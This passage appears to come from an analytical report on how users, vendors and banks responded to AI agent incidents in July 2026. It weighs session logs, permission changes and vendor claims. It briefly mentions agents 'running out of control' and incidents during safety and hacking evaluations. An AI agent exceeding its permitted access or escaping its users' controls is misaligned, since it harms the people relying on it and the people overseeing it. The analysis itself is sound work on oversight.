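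Vendors have described how customers reacted but have given no figures. In ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, Warren Olivier of the data company Cloudera says that nobody is walking away from open AI infrastructure and that organisations now take the agents running on it more seriously. Several other people quoted work for companies that sell security products, so they benefit if customers are worried. According to an Infoseek News headline in HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, American banks are tightening controls to prevent AI agents from running out of control. The headline doesn't give a number of banks or link the change to the July attacks, but it is a reason not to assume that firms did nothing.

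The public logs of coding sessions come closest to a direct record, since they run from January to September 2026. They show no sign of a large, lasting rise in intervention after July. But a brief reaction might not be visible in an average, and a developer who cut off her agent's internet access might interrupt it no more often than before.

A lack of response also wouldn't show that users ignore reliability. Anthropic's agents ran in those evaluations without the safeguards the company applies to its public models, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Someone who uses an agent to tidy spreadsheets might reasonably decide that the incidents were weak evidence about her own risk.

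Claude Code's records from August would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic released them, because auto mode became the default for many users about a month after the attack. A useful comparison would count how many people on the Enterprise plan, which got the new default later, removed permission rules or blocked network access in the weeks before and after the disclosures. It should separate changes by administrators from changes by individual users.
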